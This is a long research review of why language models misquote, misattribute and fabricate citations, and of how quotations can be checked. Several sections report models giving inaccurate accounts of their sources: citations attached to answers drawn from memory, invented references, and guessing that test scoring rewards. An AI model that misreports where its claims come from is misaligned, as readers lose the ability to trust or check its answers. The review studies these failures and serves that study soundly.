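They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer, usually about 100 words, and having it continue the text or answer a question about it. They checked whether the model could recall the fact without the article by asking four closed-book questions. Two followed the order of the original sentence, as in "Where did Oasis play their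 first gig?", and two reversed it, as in "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

They used these definitions:

- **Stored:** the model is right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks with the article's text.
- **Recalled:** the model is right more than half the time on all four questions without it.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this definition, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer at once. The gap was larger for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

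But the definitions exaggerate the difference, because passing one of two tests is easier than passing all four. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any test about an obscure fact, with or without the article. If the tests are independent, the model will appear to have stored 96% of such facts and to recall 41%. For a better-known fact with a 90% chance, the figures are 99% and 66%. The scoring alone would therefore produce a small gap in storage and a large gap in recall between obscure and better-known facts. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect would be smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the result.

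Other findings from Calderon and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering also helped. Among the models designed for this, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so the reasoning may have given the models extra cues. It could also have helped them work out answers from related facts.

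Unlike Jang and colleagues, they found that rewording a question made no significant difference. The larger models may have been trained on enough kinds of question that most wordings work equally well. Reversing the question still made a difference, as did changing a person's name in the experiments by Nishida and colleagues.

The task in which the model continued the article is the closest comparison for quotations. The exact words before a missing detail seem to be a very good cue, and longer cues are better. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that exact recall increased by about the same amount each time the prompt's length doubled. A user who asks for a famous line from a speech provides a much weaker cue than one who pastes in the paragraph before it.

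### A guess instead of a blank

Missing, confused and unreachable details could all explain why a model doesn't produce the right answer, but not why it produces a wrong one instead of leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that training encourages models to guess.

When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. The real date is in autumn.

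Part of their explanation concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. To avoid false statements, a model must in effect distinguish them from true ones. It can learn to do this for spelling, which follows patterns, but not for the birthday of someone it has never read about. Kalai and colleagues compare the model's error rate with how often it would misclassify statements if half of them were true and half false:

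error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − *δ*

The term *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is usually small after this initial training. If the model has no information about a birthday, it can do no better than chance, so the misclassification rate is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny. The error rate is therefore close to 1 unless the model declines to answer.

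A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, developers should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proofs assume training data without errors, and the errors in real data would tend to make the problem worse.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Developers who choose models by their scores on tests without this penalty will therefore tend to favour the ones that guess.

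If this is what causes near-quotes, letting a model leave blanks should make them less common. Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but 85 of the 100 references still contained errors. The model may have used the option occasionally, since one of its invented references has no volume or page numbers. Because the prompt allowed empty fields, Niimi seems to go too far in arguing that the instruction to return only structured data, with no explanation, effectively prevented the model from indicating that it lacked information.

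Models may be especially prone to guessing when they quote, because the quotations they learn from seldom leave out a date or mark it as uncertain. The result about facts seen only once, though, cannot explain a wrong date in Roosevelt's speech, which appears on a great many web pages. Guessing also doesn't explain why a model would choose 8 December over any other day, so one of the other explanations must also be right.

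### Telling the explanations apart

To separate these explanations, researchers could take a quotation that a model gets wrong and change the conditions.

| Explanation | What the wrong detail should look like | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning fills the slot | It suits the passage and changes little when the prompt is reworded | Details the model learns about the event from other texts change its errors in predictable ways |
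| Similar records interfere | It belongs to a real, similar record | The error becomes rarer when researchers leave the similar record out of training |
| The detail is stored but not reached | It can take any form | A longer exact prefix or a multiple-choice question brings back the right detail |
| Training rewards guessing | It often varies from one attempt to the next | The model leaves the slot blank when training no longer penalizes blanks |

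The test with a longer prefix needs a control, because any extra text could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could compare the exact preceding paragraph with a paraphrase of the same length. If both produced the right date, the model could be finding it through the passage's meaning, but if only the exact paragraph did, the wording itself would be the cue. Success with a longer prefix would not prove that poor access was the only problem, because the added words might also reduce interference by appearing in only one of the competing records.

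A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may have only a weak memory of the answer, not a strong one it cannot reach. For example, a model that gives the right town a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest over hundreds of others will rarely name that town unprompted, but it may choose it every time from a list of four. The wrong options should include details from similar records. A model that regularly chose one of those details would be showing interference, while one that chose evenly among all four options would probably have stored nothing useful.

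The most direct test of interference would be to train several versions of a new model on data that includes invented passages. Researchers could insert one sentence the same number of times in each version's training data and vary only the number of near-copies with different dates. If adding near-copies made the model recall the phrasing more reliably and the date less reliably, that would be evidence that interference can produce near-quotes with wrong dates.

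For commercial models, Niimi's reference to the Goodfellow paper would be a good first test. A researcher could give GPT-4.1 the 2020 paper's authors, exact title and journal and ask for its page numbers, which are 139–144. If the model answered correctly, then it had earlier either failed to access the page numbers or confused the paper with another. If it answered incorrectly, the researcher could ask it to choose between the right pages and those of several similar papers.

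## Whether a model can tell where a claim came from

The version of Roosevelt's sentence that credits Churchill has every word right but the wrong speaker. Avoiding that mistake takes source memory, which is knowing where one learned something, as distinct from knowing the information itself.

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that people often judge where a memory came from by what the memory is like, instead of remembering the source. As Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) summarize this account in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, memories of outside events tend to have more detail about sensations and setting, while memories of things people thought up tend to include traces of the mental work involved. For example, someone who remembers the newsreader's voice will conclude that a story came from the radio. This method can fail when a thought took no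 effort, which may be part of the reason people falsely remember hearing "sleep".

Ordinary training gives a language model even less information about where a claim came from. The developers' files may record which website a page came from, but the model receives only the page's tokens, so it can learn the origin only if some text states it. Many pages credit the phrase "a date which will live in infamy" to Roosevelt, and a model can learn that as it learns any other fact. If a page names neither its author nor its publisher, its style offers at most a hint of its origin.

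A model may therefore be able to attribute a line to the right work without having trained on that work. Many people who have never read *Hamlet* can say where "To be, or not to be" comes from. It is harder for a model to identify the document it learned something from.

### Recognizing a book from a passage

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, tested the easier ability by asking models to name the book and author of passages from 20 English-language novels. They used the original passages, published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and new machine translations into six languages in which they could find no published version, including Yoruba and Tahitian. GPT-4o identified both book and author for 92.3% of the English passages, 83.4% of the published translations and 69.4% of the new ones. On books published in 2024, models scored close to zero.

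The new translations share little wording with anything in the training data, so GPT-4o seems to have recognized the passages by their meaning. But names survive translation. Each of these passages contained one character's name, and a reader who meets Alice and a white rabbit needs no memory of the particular page. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the name masked. These are the averages for all the models they tested:

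| Passages | Name visible | Name masked |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | 63.8% | 33.6% |
| Published translations | 47.2% | 13.3% |
| New machine translations | 36.5% | 6.7% |

Passages that never contained a name gave results similar to those of the masked passages, so the gap left by the mask doesn't explain the drop. Shuffling a passage's words destroys most of its meaning but keeps the names, and it lowered scores by only 3 to 8 points in the new translations.

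That leaves 6.7% as a rough estimate of how often models can identify a source from its meaning, with little help from names or wording. It may be too low, since the machine translations were imperfect and models may read Tahitian badly. But models read Spanish far better and still averaged only 13.3% on the published translations, some of which may have been in their training data. So a model can sometimes recognize a source by its meaning, but it relies mostly on names. The original wording also seems to help, since models still identified the source of a third of the English passages without the name.

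In another test, the model had to supply the masked name. GPT-4o got it right in 38.6% of the English passages, compared with 92.3% when it had to name the book. The comparison favours book-naming because the passages in that test still included the name. Two kinds of error look like interference. Nearly all the wrong names belonged to other characters, sometimes from the same book, and models sometimes named the right author but the wrong title, often a different Harry Potter novel.

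### Teaching a model to cite its training data

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to supply what ordinary training leaves out. They worked with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters:

1. They generated 100,000 short documents, each listing facts about two to four invented people. No fact appeared in more than one document.
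2. They gave each document an identifier made from the surnames in it. A document about people called Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin became "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They trained the model on the documents with the identifiers in the text. Training programs usually pack several documents into one sequence, so the researchers blocked attention between documents to stop the model linking an identifier to a neighbour's facts.
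4. Using questions about half of the documents, they trained the model to give an answer followed by an identifier.
5. They tested it on the other half, and let it produce only identifiers that existed.

The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly when the identifier followed every sentence, and it ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those answers. The surnames helped somewhat, since a question about Lora Johnston points to identifiers containing "joh". But with random eight-digit identifiers, the model still ranked the right document first for 39.8% of its correct answers.

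An identifier worked poorly when it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. When it comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a test question supplies only one fact. Khalifa and colleagues got around this by training the model to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier. The model then relied on exact recall of the text to identify its source.

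The model also had to see each document with its sentences in several orders. Copying the facts into additional documents improved its answers but not its citations. Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English.

Real documents are less tidy than lists of invented facts. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents, with each document's title as its identifier. When they just added the title to the text, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters cited the right scientific paper only 2.4% of the time. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked for Khalifa and colleagues, raised this to only 2.5%.

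Explicit practice helped much more. The researchers generated questions that named a document and asked about its facts, and others whose answers cited several documents. This added about seven times as much text as was in the original documents. Citation precision, the share of citations that were correct, rose to 32.6% for scientific papers and 24.4% for the invented documents. GPT-4.1 answered the science questions far better, scoring 93.0, but none of its citations matched. It had no such practice, and the researchers could not restrict it to titles on their list.

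A further test suggests that repetition had tied the titles to the documents' wording rather than to their facts. After extra passes through the invented documents, the model could name a document's title from the full text 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. From a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. The practice questions raised the two figures to 95.2% and 54.2%. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar dependence on wording when their biographies appeared in only one wording.

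Even a correct citation of this kind shows only that the model has linked a claim to a document that supports it. In the data from Khalifa and colleagues, each fact had a single source, so the document that supported a fact was also the one the model learned it from. Most real facts appear in many documents, so a model could learn a fact from one and cite another.

### Citing a passage without using it

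Many chatbots instead get their citations from a program that searches for relevant passages and puts them in the context with numbers, which the model adds to its sentences. The model can still answer from parametric memory and attach a number afterwards. If the passage agrees with that memory, the answer looks the same either way.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the passages it was given or from parametric memory. They looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value must have taken it from the passages, while one that repeated the original must have used parametric memory, because the passages no longer contained it. The researchers excluded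 cases where the question contained the original value, and discarded answers that contained neither value.

The model was asked when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. It correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but its citation of passages 1 and 2 was wrong because the edited passages gave 1866. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the model answered 1967. That date is wrong, but the citation was accurate because the date came from the edited passages.

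The main test used 800 questions with five Wikipedia passages each.

| Model | Claims from parametric memory | Share of those with a citation | Share of claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
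| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they drew from parametric memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost useless for telling whether the model used the passage. The two smallest models cited less often in both cases, probably because they were worse at following the format.

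The rates in the first column depend heavily on the false value. When Abbas and colleagues moved the year by only 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5 7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% for a shift of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small shift probably gives the better estimate for ordinary use. The largest model often gave the false date but flagged it as doubtful. For example, it answered that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

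An early version of the experiment left the titles unedited, so a model could read "2016" in the heading of a passage whose text had a different year. The researchers would have credited that answer to memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as a wrong capital for a country. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, so no single percentage can describe how often a given model ignores its sources.

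Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the uncited use of memory without editing any passages. Developers usually check a citation with a second model that judges whether the passage supports the claim. These checkers did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from parametric memory. The researchers argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary passages, where the support may be real, but it does not explain this result, because the cited passages in this test contradicted the claims. The checkers seem to have missed a wrong year in a passage on the right subject, which is a failure to read a content slot.

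Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages gave a better signal. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this method ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. But it mostly detects whether the model can produce the original value without the passages. Qwen2.5 7B could do this for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those. Using this method to flag suspicious citations would produce more false alarms than correct warnings for every model tested.

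### What models report about their own sources

A user can also ask the model where its answer came from. Ranjan and colleagues adapted a test from research on people. The model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and later had to label that word as external or internal. When six open-weight models answered immediately, they correctly labelled all the words they had made up. Their accuracy on supplied words varied, partly because they sometimes failed to copy the word. If a model wrote its own word instead, "internal" was arguably the right label.

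The models did much worse when they worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began. Without feedback, they correctly labelled 76% of the supplied ("external") words but only 38% of their own. Their average of 57% is not much better than the 50% a model would score by always answering "external". Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. People also tend to mistake their own words for ones they saw, but the similarity may be superficial because the models could in principle consult the text of the conversation. The researchers left the context length at the software's default setting, so early pairs may have dropped out of the longer conversations. The test concerns memory of a conversation, not of training data.

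A related skill is judging whether an answer rests on training at all. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about material from their public training data and about later events, then had the models judge their own answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's judgements were right 80% to 84% of the time on the training material and about 54% of the time on later events. The higher score doesn't necessarily show that the model was aware of what it knew, because 80% to 83% of its answers on the training material were correct, and a model that approved every answer would have scored about as well.

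Researchers have also looked for a claim's source using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave models false statements and trained probes to predict whether the answer would follow the statement or the model's memory. Their best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a probe might detect a conflict between the statement and the model's memory rather than the source of the answer.

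Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts between passage and memory. They took Wikipedia passages and either removed a name the model knew, so that it had to come from memory, or left in a name the model didn't know, so that it had to come from the passage. Their probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at telling the two cases apart. A classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.65, so the text alone partly revealed which case it was. The researchers then placed the right answer in an unrelated passage that didn't help with the question. The simple probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex one's to 0.541, close to chance. The probes had therefore partly learned to detect whether the answer appeared in the context, rather than whether the model took it from there.

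Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared each model's internal states with and without a document. The difference could distinguish Wikipedia passages written before March 2017, which the models had probably trained on, from passages written after January 2018. Yu and colleagues say this shows that a model probably saw a passage in training, but not which source it used for an answer. The signal disappeared on another benchmark.

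Probes show what information is present inside the network, but not whether the model uses it when asked about a source. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by intervening after the model answered and before it was asked where the answer came from. When asked, a model might reread the document, compare its answer with what it learned in training, or use a trace left from when it answered. Such a trace would be in the key-value cache, which stores vectors for earlier tokens that the model uses through attention when processing later ones.

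In one experiment, four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were given a document stating that the capital of France was Tokyo, and they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache, or swapped in one about Canada, and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Neither change affected which source the models named, even though they could quote the new document on request.

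In another experiment, two runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris". One run had a document that stated the fact, and the other had an irrelevant sentence. The researchers copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the document and all the words unchanged. The model's report of where the answer came from always matched the run that supplied the vectors.

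A report of this kind therefore depends on a trace of the model's earlier processing, and the model doesn't work it out afterwards from the visible text. The report can still be inaccurate. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" will name the document as its source, even though it would have given the same answer without the document. The trace may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. The researchers kept only runs in which the answer and the report were the expected ones, so the experiment could not measure how often reports are wrong.

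Some evidence links the trace to which source the model uses. Afendulev and colleagues found a direction in the cached vectors that reversed nearly all reports of where answers came from when they added or subtracted it after the answer. When they applied it while the model was answering, it changed whether the answer came from the document or from memory in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the change. This can fit Johnson's account of people, since a trace of how the model produced an answer is a quality of the memory and need not be a label. Models might also report their sources more accurately when asked directly than they did through the citations in "Cited but Unused", but Abbas and colleagues did not ask them directly.

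### Tracing an output to the training text

None of these reports identifies the training document behind an answer, but researchers with access to the training data can search for it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, searches the training text for word-for-word matches with a model's output. Its index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. The tool then displays the documents that contain long, unusual matches.

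A match proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from the matching document, since near-copies may have contributed. The absence of a match can be more informative, because the model cannot have recalled a long quotation exactly if it appears nowhere in the complete training text.

Text matching is much weaker evidence about facts. A paraphrased fact may match no text, and a near-quote may match in pieces. Suppose a model misquotes Roosevelt's speech as "December 8, 1941—a date which will live in infamy." The date appears in many accounts of the speech because he gave it that day, and the words from "1941" onward are in the speech itself. A search could therefore match every part of the misquotation even if no source contains the whole.

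Influence functions don't need matching words. They estimate how an output would change if a training document had counted slightly more. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, and Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2023. For a document *z* and an output *y*:

influence of *z* on *y* ≈ *g*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

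Here *g* is the gradient of a text's log probability and *H* is the curvature of the training loss. The influence is large when the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the output more probable, after adjusting for how sharply those changes would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Grosse and colleagues approximated *H* with a refinement of K-FAC, the method Merullo and colleagues used.

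A researcher can apply the formula to a single token, such as the "7" in "December 7", to examine a fact separately from the wording around it. A high score suggests that the document made the token more likely, but the document may not state the fact. For example, a page about another event on 7 December could also raise the probability of "7". Tyler Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that contained a given fact, but worse at finding passages that affected the model's prediction.

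A model's knowledge of a well-known fact may not come from any single document. So many pages give the date of the Pearl Harbor attack that removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the model's answer.

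## Checking quotations and citations

Most readers can compare a quotation with its cited source, even though few can search the model's training data. How often they find an error depends on whether the model recalled the material from parametric memory or copied it from text in its context.

### References from memory

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested recall without web search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models from eight developers to supply it, along with an identifier for the paper. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes, which the researchers count as fabrication. Only 14.9% of responses got every part of the reference right. Newer models did better, and for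 the five released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and 31.8% were fully correct.

Fabrication ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of requests. When it gave a reference, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Of the other 25 models, only one declined more than 3% of requests.

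These rates may overstate fabrication in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that the researchers had found in print, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. But the researchers accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage, so the share of usable references could be lower than 31.8%.

Topaz and colleagues found that when a reference's identifier led to a real paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. Models usually got the first author right and invented the rest. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 was poor at both co-authors and journal names. The studies may differ on journal names because the 97.1% figure covers only references with a working identifier. When the title was real but the identifier wasn't right, the journal was correct only 67.7% of the time.

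Models that cite real papers equally often can differ greatly in how accurately they give the details. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both cited real papers in about 77% of responses, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Opus was the most accurate model, and it got every field right in only 54.6% of its responses.

### Quotations from supplied text

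In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which it had allowed to read its website. Owen (2025) reported that 13% of the quotations these assistants attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article.

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) on a larger study of the same four assistants, with journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 1,053 responses contained direct quotations, and that 12% of these had significant problems with the quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. Comparing the 12% with the BBC's earlier 13% doesn't show whether the assistants improved, because the 12% is a share of responses and the 13% is a share of quotations.

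A BBC article about a strike in Birmingham quoted a union leader on "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It kept the number but changed the wording, as one would expect from a person who remembered the gist, which is the opposite of the fault in the December 8 version of Roosevelt's sentence. Other errors were more serious. Perplexity changed a statement that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation" into one that they "remain unmet". ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with words that its own source attributed to one of his ministers.

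Both studies judged finished answers, so they can't show whether an assistant had the full article in its context. Some of the quotations may have come from parametric memory, with a citation added afterwards.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models the same sections of clinical guidelines and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program then looked for each quotation in the section the model had cited, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing ellipses. At least 94% of quotations passed for 11 of the models, including 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other three, all lightweight models, scored between 66% and 79%. Most of the quotations were a sentence or two long, and at that length the best current models hardly ever misquote a text they can read.

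Models still make mistakes on longer or more awkward requests. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of passages from speeches in the US Congress, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. In one failure, it returned three genuine sentences but left out two that came before the last one. The speaker ended by regretting that nobody had put up a plaque to honour police officers who died. Without the missing sentences, "That is not happening" seemed to refer to something else.

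### Why copying goes wrong

A language model normally has no separate operation for copying, so the source in its context is only one influence on each token it writes. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how far the correct next token's score exceeded the best alternative's. The gap was usually large, and errors clustered where it was close to zero. For example, one model copying a random key changed "IPv" to "Ipv" but got the surrounding characters right.

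Models can also end a quotation in the wrong place. In another of their examples, a model stopped a sentence early, after a full stop that looked like a natural ending. In others, models continued past the end of the passage. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, reproduced the requested contract clauses exactly only 56% of the time, but that task also required finding the right clauses and putting them in a set format. Three small models averaged 14% on it at first and 95% after some training on the task, so most of their early failures were probably not failures to copy.

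Repetition in the source causes a different kind of error. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three often failed, and did worse on more repetitive strings. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones.

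Wen and colleagues suggest that a model copies text by finding an earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and repeating whatever came next, rather than by keeping count of its position in the source. This works well when those tokens occur only once. But if a document contains the minutes of ten meetings, the words "met in the town hall at" may be followed by ten different towns, and a model quoting the minutes for Leeds could slip into those for York. Wen and colleagues tested only artificial strings and lists of data. If the same thing happens in prose, it would be interference within the context, like GPT-4.1's confusion of objects and locations in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

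Numbers are also harder to copy than words because the surrounding text gives little help in correcting a wrong digit. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to copy lists of 28-digit decimals into a program. About four in ten runs were perfect when the list had 100 numbers, but none of 4,400 runs was perfect when it had 300 or 500.

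Small errors add up over a long list, but they can't explain all of this. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of the numbers, so the models were often no longer doing the task. Reproducing a quotation with one or two dates is far easier.

### Four checks on one quotation

Suppose a chatbot writes that Roosevelt expected the attack on Pearl Harbor to be remembered as a disgrace. It quotes him as saying "Yesterday, December 8, 1941—a date which will live in infamy" and links to a transcript of the speech. A reader can make four checks, each of which can establish something different.

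An exact string search looks for the quotation, character by character, in a collection of texts. A match proves that those words are in the collection. Here the search finds no match, but that doesn't show that the quotation is seriously wrong, because a missing comma would also prevent a match. Even if the program ignored differences in capitals, spacing and dashes, as the one in the clinical test did, the December 8 version would still fail. The program should search for the whole quotation, because each of the three sentences GPT-5 returned from the speech in Congress would pass if searched for separately.

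Fuzzy matching finds the stretch of text most like the quotation and scores the resemblance. One common formula is

similarity = 2 × (matching characters) ÷ (total characters in both texts)

The quotation matches 59 of the 60 characters in the closest stretch of the speech, so its similarity is 118/120, or 0.983. A version with the right date but neither comma would score 116/118, which is also 0.983. Like edit distance, the formula gives a digit no more weight than a comma, so no threshold can accept the missing commas and still reject the wrong date.

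Thresholds in use are much lower than 0.983. Topaz and colleagues used 0.90 to find possible matches for paper titles, then reviewed each by hand. The script in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if it scores at least 0.8, which would allow 12 wrong characters out of 60. The script also compares the quotation with a whole passage rather than with the part that matches it best. A perfect 100-character quotation from a 500-character passage would score 200/600, or 0.33, and the script would label it inaccurate.

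Fuzzy matching is more useful for finding the right passage in the source than for approving the quotation. Once it has found the passage, a program can list the names, dates and numbers in both versions and compare them in order. If a quotation from Roosevelt's Pearl Harbor speech has December 8 where the speech has December 7, it fails. The program must compare the quotation with only the matching passage, because Roosevelt gave the speech on December 8 and that date probably appears at the top of the transcript. The comparison can still miss a change to an ordinary word, such as a dropped "not", so a person should check any other differences.

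Retrieving the cited page shows whether the source exists, whether it is the work described in the citation, and whether it attributes the words to the same speaker. The citation in this example passes because its link leads to Roosevelt's speech, but the version that credits Churchill would fail.

A working link or identifier can lead to the wrong paper. In the biomedical study, one model gave the exact title of a paper on fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. A search can also miss a real reference. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had models fill in missing citations and looked up the titles in a database. A web search for 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles showed that 21 were correct references.

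The table compares the December 8 quotation with three others.

| Quotation | Exact search | Fuzzy match (0.90) | Names and numbers | Cited page and speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, with December 8 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Roosevelt, with both commas missing | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Roosevelt's exact words, credited to Churchill | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
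| Perplexity's quotation about pay cuts | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The fourth check is whether the page supports the claim that the quotation accompanies. The chatbot claimed that Roosevelt expected the attack to be remembered as a disgrace. The speech supports that claim, so the December 8 quotation passes again. A system that checked only for a fuzzy match, a working link and support for the claim would approve the quotation despite its wrong date.

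An accurate quotation may also fail to support the claim beside it. In the clinical test, Claude Opus 5 gave at least one accurate quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one case it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave the dose and the purpose without the week. Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched those sections, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

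Developers often use another language model to judge whether a source supports a claim, and such models tend to accept a page that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real legal citations and replaced either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases but, in court opinions, only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. Looking up the case in a database would not catch a wrong page, since the case is real. In one court filing, the lawyers cited a real case correctly but attributed to it a quotation that does not appear in the opinion.

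False alarms make these judges harder to use. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 13.1% of the correct citations. If 5 out of 100 citations gave the wrong page, it would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the 95 correct ones. The true results may be slightly better, because some altered page numbers may have pointed to pages that also supported the claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample from the court opinions agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time.

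### Keeping the exact text outside the model

A system can run these checks only if it has the original text. To save space, many developers store only a model's summaries of documents or conversations. *Fidelity Before Structure* (Tao An, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a programming assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere." A summary might record that the user prefers type hints but omit the word "everywhere". In a test with planted details of this kind, a system that stored summaries gave the exact answer 14.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% for one that retrieved the original wording.

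The main experiment used two sets of questions about long conversations. One version of the system stored the conversations as unaltered chunks of 512 characters, and the other stored facts that a model had extracted from them. Both versions used the same search method and had GPT-4o answer the questions. The version with unaltered chunks answered 43.9% of the first set correctly, compared with 28.0% for the version with extracted facts. On the second set, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. Keeping the exact wording helped even though the grading accepted paraphrased answers.

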